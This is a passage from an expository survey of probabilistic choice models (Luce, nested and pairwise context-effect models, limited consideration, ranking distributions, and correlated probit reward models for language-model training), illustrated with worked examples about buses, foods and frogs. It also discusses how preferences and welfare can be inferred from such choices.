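μ(apples), μ(bread)[1 − μ(apples)] and μ(cheese)[1 − μ(apples)][1 − μ(bread)],

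where μ(a) = v(a)/[V(M) + o(M)] and o(M) allows for a deliberate decision to take nothing.

Suppose o(M) is 0, apples and bread each have a weight of 1, and cheese has a weight of 2. From {apples, bread}, the person takes apples 50% of the time, bread 25% and nothing 25%. When cheese is added, apples fall to 25% and bread to 19%, so the odds of apples to bread drop from 2 to 1.33. Bread falls proportionally less because the person now passes over apples more often, and so reaches bread more often.

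An analyst can infer the order of attention from the direction in which the odds change, then use that order to correct the odds. Dividing each alternative's probability by the probability that the person had taken nothing earlier in the order gives 0.5 for both apples and bread in the first set and 0.25 for both in the second, so the corrected odds are 1 in each set. The correction requires a record of occasions when people took nothing, and it works only if the same order applies in every set. If the odds changed because a decoy made bread easier to justify, the analyst would wrongly attribute the change to an order of attention.

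### Effects that add up pair by pair

A less committed approach lets every alternative raise or lower the appeal of every other. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, start from the fact that any choice probabilities have an exact description in terms of each item's own appeal, the effect of each other item on it, the effect of each pair of other items, and so on. They keep the first two layers:

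P(a, M) = exp[s(a) + Σ e(a, c)] / Σ exp[s(b) + Σ e(b, c)].

Here s(a) is a's own log-weight and e(a, c) is the effect of c's presence on a. The sums of effects run over the other members of M. For ten alternatives the model has 89 free parameters, compared with nine for the Luce model and 4,097 for a complete description.

The values of the s terms depend on a convention, even though the terms resemble the logarithm of a preference prior. Raising s(a) and lowering all the effects on a can leave the predictions for sets of one size unchanged, and Seshadri and colleagues prove that data from sets of a single size never identify the model. Observing all the pairs and all the triples is enough to identify it if there are at least four alternatives. Even then, the analyst must decide what counts as an item's own appeal, for example by making the effects of each item on the others average to zero.

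With three alternatives, the model can fit any choices. It fits the bus example if each bus halves the other's weight. The model first restricts choices when there is a fourth alternative, and that restriction can be wrong. If the company adds a green bus, each bus now has two others halving its weight, so each bus has a weight of 1/4 and the car's share rises to 4/7, or 57%. With four colours it would be 67%. The model predicts more driving as buses are added because it counts the same similarity again for every pair of buses. Seshadri and colleagues recommend the model as an approximation for fairly small sets.

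### Several priors at once

If the odds change because the data pool different people, the natural model is a mixture of preference priors,

P(a, M) = Σ π_k p_k(a)/p_k(M),

where a share π_k of the population has prior p_k. Economists call the general version *mixed logit* and usually let the weights vary continuously across people. What replaces the single prior is a distribution over priors.

Recovering that distribution is harder than recovering one prior. In the earlier example, pooled pair choices from two equal groups fitted a single prior perfectly, although neither group had that prior. Seshadri and colleagues cite a 2018 result that recovering even an equal mixture of two Luce models requires choices from sets of two different sizes. With more groups, an analyst typically assumes a shape for the distribution, such as a normal curve for the log-weights, and the results depend on that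 assumption. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) drops the assumption and derives bounds on population averages instead. One such average is the share of commuters who would drive under a new timetable, which the data can bound even if many different mixtures fit.

Repeated choices by the same people are much more informative. With enough of them, an analyst can chain each person's own odds without assuming anything about the population. But a mixture can't explain a violation of regularity, so it is the wrong model for most decoys.

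### Options that the person may have missed

Models of unobserved consideration keep one preference prior and apply it to the options that the person actually weighed:

P(a, M) = Σ c(C, M) p(a)/p(C),

where c(C, M) is the probability of considering exactly the options in C, and the sum runs over every C inside M that contains a. Some restriction on c is essential. A person who considered one option at random and took it would leave no trace of any preference, and Barseghyan and colleagues note that their model has no empirical content if people may consider only one alternative.

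A strong enough restriction can recover the prior exactly. Earlier, equal weights for a and b with b noticed half the time gave the same choices from {a, b} as weights of 3 and 1 with full attention. Now suppose the analyst knows that the person always notices a and c, that these two have equal weights, and that the chance α of noticing b is the same in every set. If b's weight is v and the others have a weight of 1, the observed shares of b give two equations:

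αv/(1 + v) = 1/4 from {a, b}, and αv/(2 + v) = 1/6 from {a, b, c}.

Dividing one by the other gives v = 1, so α = 1/2. With full attention and a weight of 1/3, b's share of choices from the larger set would have been 1/7. Telling 1/6 from 1/7 takes about 1,800 choices from that set, even if the analyst knows the odds in the pair exactly.

Several papers look for weaker assumptions that still work. According to *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018), choices determine the attention rule uniquely within a certain family of rules if attention is independent of preferences. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) shows that a single variable that varies independently of people's preferences, such as a price, can identify the distribution of preferences and part of the consideration process. The price may have to vary a lot, though. If it falls so low that everyone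 who notices an option takes it, the share of people taking it equals the share noticing it. *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility* (2024) shows that, for a common family of models, data without such extremes typically give only bounds on how often people notice each option.

### A distribution over rankings

The most general random utility model makes no assumption about weights or noise. Each person, or each person on a given day, has a strict ranking of all the alternatives and chooses the highest-ranked one available. P(a, M) is the total probability of the rankings that put a above everything else in M. The distribution over rankings replaces the prior.

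With three alternatives, choices from all the sets determine this distribution. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, give the formula. The share of people who rank a first, b second and c third is

P(b, {b, c}) − P(b, {a, b, c}),

because these are the people who take b over c but switch to a when it becomes available. For the commuter, car–red–blue has a share of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. So do car–blue–red, red–blue–car and blue–red–car. Red–car–blue has a share of 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, and so does blue–car–red. The car never comes between the two buses, so in this example the choices alone reveal that the buses are close substitutes.

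This breaks down with four alternatives. Consider two populations, each made up of two equal groups:

| | Half the people rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| First population | apples, bread, cheese, dates | bread, apples, dates, cheese |
| Second population | apples, bread, dates, cheese | bread, apples, cheese, dates |

Nobody chooses cheese or dates from a set that contains apples or bread, so those choices don't show which of the two people prefer. From {cheese, dates}, half of each population chooses cheese. The two populations therefore choose each food in the same proportions in all 11 feasible sets. But everyone who prefers apples to bread also prefers cheese to dates in the first population, and dates to cheese in the second. If these were the only data, the share of people with the ranking apples, bread, cheese, dates could be anything from 0 to 1/2.

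The shortage of information grows quickly with the number of alternatives. Four alternatives have 24 rankings, while the 11 sets give 17 free probabilities. Ten alternatives have 3,628,800 rankings and 4,097 free probabilities. Even a person who satisfies constant odds has a unique preference prior but not a unique distribution over rankings, because many distributions would produce the same choices as the one generated by the repeated draws described earlier.

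An analyst can still use linear programming to find the highest and lowest possible share for any ranking or group of rankings, since each observed probability is a sum of ranking shares. Sher and colleagues also show that some features can be recovered exactly, including the share of people who rank a given alternative first, second, third and so on, and the share who prefer one feasible set to another. The second share helps in judging a change in what a shop stocks. If the shop replaces {apples, bread} with {bread, cheese}, people who would take cheese if all three were available gain, and those who would take apples lose.

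More data or stronger assumptions can restore uniqueness. In the example with four foods, asking the same people to choose from {apples, bread} and then from {cheese, dates} would separate the two populations. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) lists several restrictions on preferences that also work. One, from a 2006 result about gambles, is that everyone maximizes expected utility. The paper also describes a 2024 proposal by Suleymanov that selects, from the distributions that fit the data, the one in which the order of higher-ranked alternatives is independent of the order of lower-ranked ones. For the four foods, that would give each of the four rankings a quarter of the population. This convention makes the answer unique, but the shop could still be serving a different population.

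The models differ most in their predictions for new sets. Suppose the bus company adds a green bus, and the commuter treats any two colours as they treat red and blue. All but the single prior reproduce the original bus choices exactly or very nearly, but they give the car different shares when all three buses are running:

| Model | Car's predicted share |
|---|---|
| Single prior, fitted to the even mix | 32% |
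| Nested logit | 50% |
| Focal Luce | not determined |
| Pairwise context effects | 57% |
| Mixture of two priors, one for each kind of commuter | 49% |
| Distribution over rankings | 50% |

### What choices from three add for AI systems

The difference between pairs and larger sets has recently become important in machine learning. To train language models, developers use *reward models*, which predict which answers people will prefer. They usually build these from people's choices between two answers. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues point out that the standard version is the Luce model, which gives all users the same underlying utilities. They instead study a *correlated probit* model, in which the utilities of n items follow a joint normal distribution with means μ and covariances Σ. If two items have a positive covariance, people who like one more than average tend to like the other more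 too, so a person's past choices help predict their next one.

In this model, μ and Σ together take the place of the preference prior. The probability of choosing i over j is

Φ[(μ_i − μ_j) / √(Σ_ii + Σ_jj − 2Σ_ij)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A pair therefore reveals only a ratio between a difference in means and the spread of that difference. If all the means are equal, every pair splits evenly whatever the covariances are. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for any three or more items, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances give exactly the same choices from pairs.

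Choices among three options can reveal a correlation between utilities that pairwise choices don't. Suppose the utilities of the car and the two buses have the same mean and variance, and the car's utility is independent of the buses'. The car then gets 1/3 of the choices from the full set if the buses' utilities are independent of each other, 43% if their correlation is 0.8, and 1/2 if they are perfectly correlated. In all three cases, choices between any two of the vehicles split evenly.

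Their general proof starts with the six possible rankings of three items. Only differences in utility affect choices, and for three items these differences lie in a plane, which the rankings divide into six slices. The shares of people in the six slices determine the normal distribution's centre and shape, but not its overall scale. When two triples share a pair of items, the variance of the utility difference between those items must be the same in both, which fixes the scale of one triple relative to the other. This is a form of chaining that uses overlapping triples instead of overlapping feasible sets.

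Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also give an estimator that runs in polynomial time. With probability at least 1 − η, it finds every mean and covariance to within ε if the number of observations is at least

C n² ε⁻² γ⁻²⁴ log(n/η) log⁶(n/(γε)),

where C is a constant and γ is a lower bound on the probability of each ranking of any three items. They prove that any method needs a number of observations of order n²/ε², because every pair of items has to appear together about 1/ε² times. The estimator is therefore close to the best possible as n grows and ε shrinks. As a guide to sample size, the bound is useless. Six rankings share the probability, so γ can't exceed 1/6, and even then γ⁻²⁴ is nearly 5 × 10¹⁸. The guarantee also assumes that each observation is a full ranking of three items, which contains more information than a single choice.

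In experiments by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, the models were given a person's ranking of four items and predicted that person's choice between two others. On artificial data with equal means and strong correlations, the Luce model and the probit model trained on pairs were both correct about half the time, no better than guessing. The probit model trained on choices among three items was correct 79% of the time. On real ratings of films and jokes and rankings of sushi, training on choices among three items instead of pairs improved the probit model's accuracy by about one to five percentage points. But it beat the much simpler Luce model by at most two points, and often not at all. The researchers attribute this small advantage to strong average preferences in the data, which a single prior can capture.

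Correlations matter more for deciding which set to offer. When used to choose the best menu of two kinds of sushi, the Luce model selected fatty tuna and regular tuna, the two with the broadest appeal. The correlated model replaced fatty tuna with sea urchin, which many people dislike but suits those who don't care for tuna. More people then found one of their favourites on the menu.

### Which preference to report

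An economist who wants to know what is good for someone, and not only what they will choose, has to decide what to infer about their preferences when the odds change. In the focal, perception-adjusted and consideration models, the person has a stable prior and the context distorts it. This interpretation is most convincing when an experimenter can remove the supposed distortion. If someone overlooked an option, pointing it out should bring the odds to the value that the recovered prior predicts.

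Giving more weight to choices from one set than another is harder to defend when nobody can say which set is free of distortion. Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Choice and individual welfare*, imagine buying a gift for a friend who picks x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. The direct comparison favours x, but y was chosen over more alternatives. A rule that gives priority to choices from pairs selects x, but the friend's choices don't justify that rule.

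*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) explains that even choices from a single pair don't reveal a preference without some assumption about noise. Suppose a person gets 1 more unit of utility from tea than from coffee on 60% of days, and 10 more from coffee than from tea on the rest. They choose tea more often, although coffee has the higher average utility. Response times can help, because people tend to decide faster when the difference in utility is large. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that tea has at least as high an average utility as coffee if, within every time limit, the person chooses tea at least as often as coffee. If the quick choices are mostly coffee, the 60% share for tea doesn't show which drink has the higher average utility.

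The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious standard in 2009. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Under positivity, every available option has some chance of being chosen, so no pair meets this standard. A natural adaptation ranks x above y if the odds favour x in every observed set that contains both. For the frogs, the odds of A to C are 5.3 in the pair and 3.2 in the full set, and those of B to C are 2.2 and 1.6, so A and B both rank above C. The odds of A to B are 0.59 in the pair and 1.96 in the full set, so those two remain unranked. An analyst can report the range of odds instead of a single figure. However, each new set can remove a comparison but never restore one, so a thorough study may leave very few options ranked.

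Chambers and Hayashi's own proposal always gives a complete ranking. They require that if two sets of choice data each rank x above y, any mixture of the two does as well. Under this and some further conditions, they prove that the analyst must score each alternative by a weighted sum of its choice probabilities across sets. The weights express a "prior view" of how much a choice from each set should count. If all the frogs' sets of available calls count equally, A scores 1.76, B 1.60 and C 0.64. If only the pairs count, B ranks above A, by 1.32 to 1.21. A ranks above B once the full set counts for more than about 0.4 of a pair.

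Chambers and Hayashi describe the result as a suitable proxy for welfare, since they doubt anyone can say what a "true" preference would look like. The closest-fit prior is also a compromise between sets, but its weights come from how often the researcher offered each one. Anyone who reports it as the person's real preference has made the same kind of value judgement without deliberately choosing the weights. Similar alternatives also affect the scores. With equal weights on the three pairs and the full set, the car gets 1.5 points and each bus 1.25, although the commuter takes the car half the time when the only other option is one of the buses.

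The remaining position is that the person has no preference prior, and perhaps no settled preference, until a particular decision comes up. Simonson's battery experiment fits this view well, because the odds between the same two batteries were 1.9 or 0.67 depending on what else the question described. Someone who holds this view can still report both figures and predict what will happen when the same descriptions appear again, but has no basis for calling either figure a distortion or for predicting the odds under an untried description.
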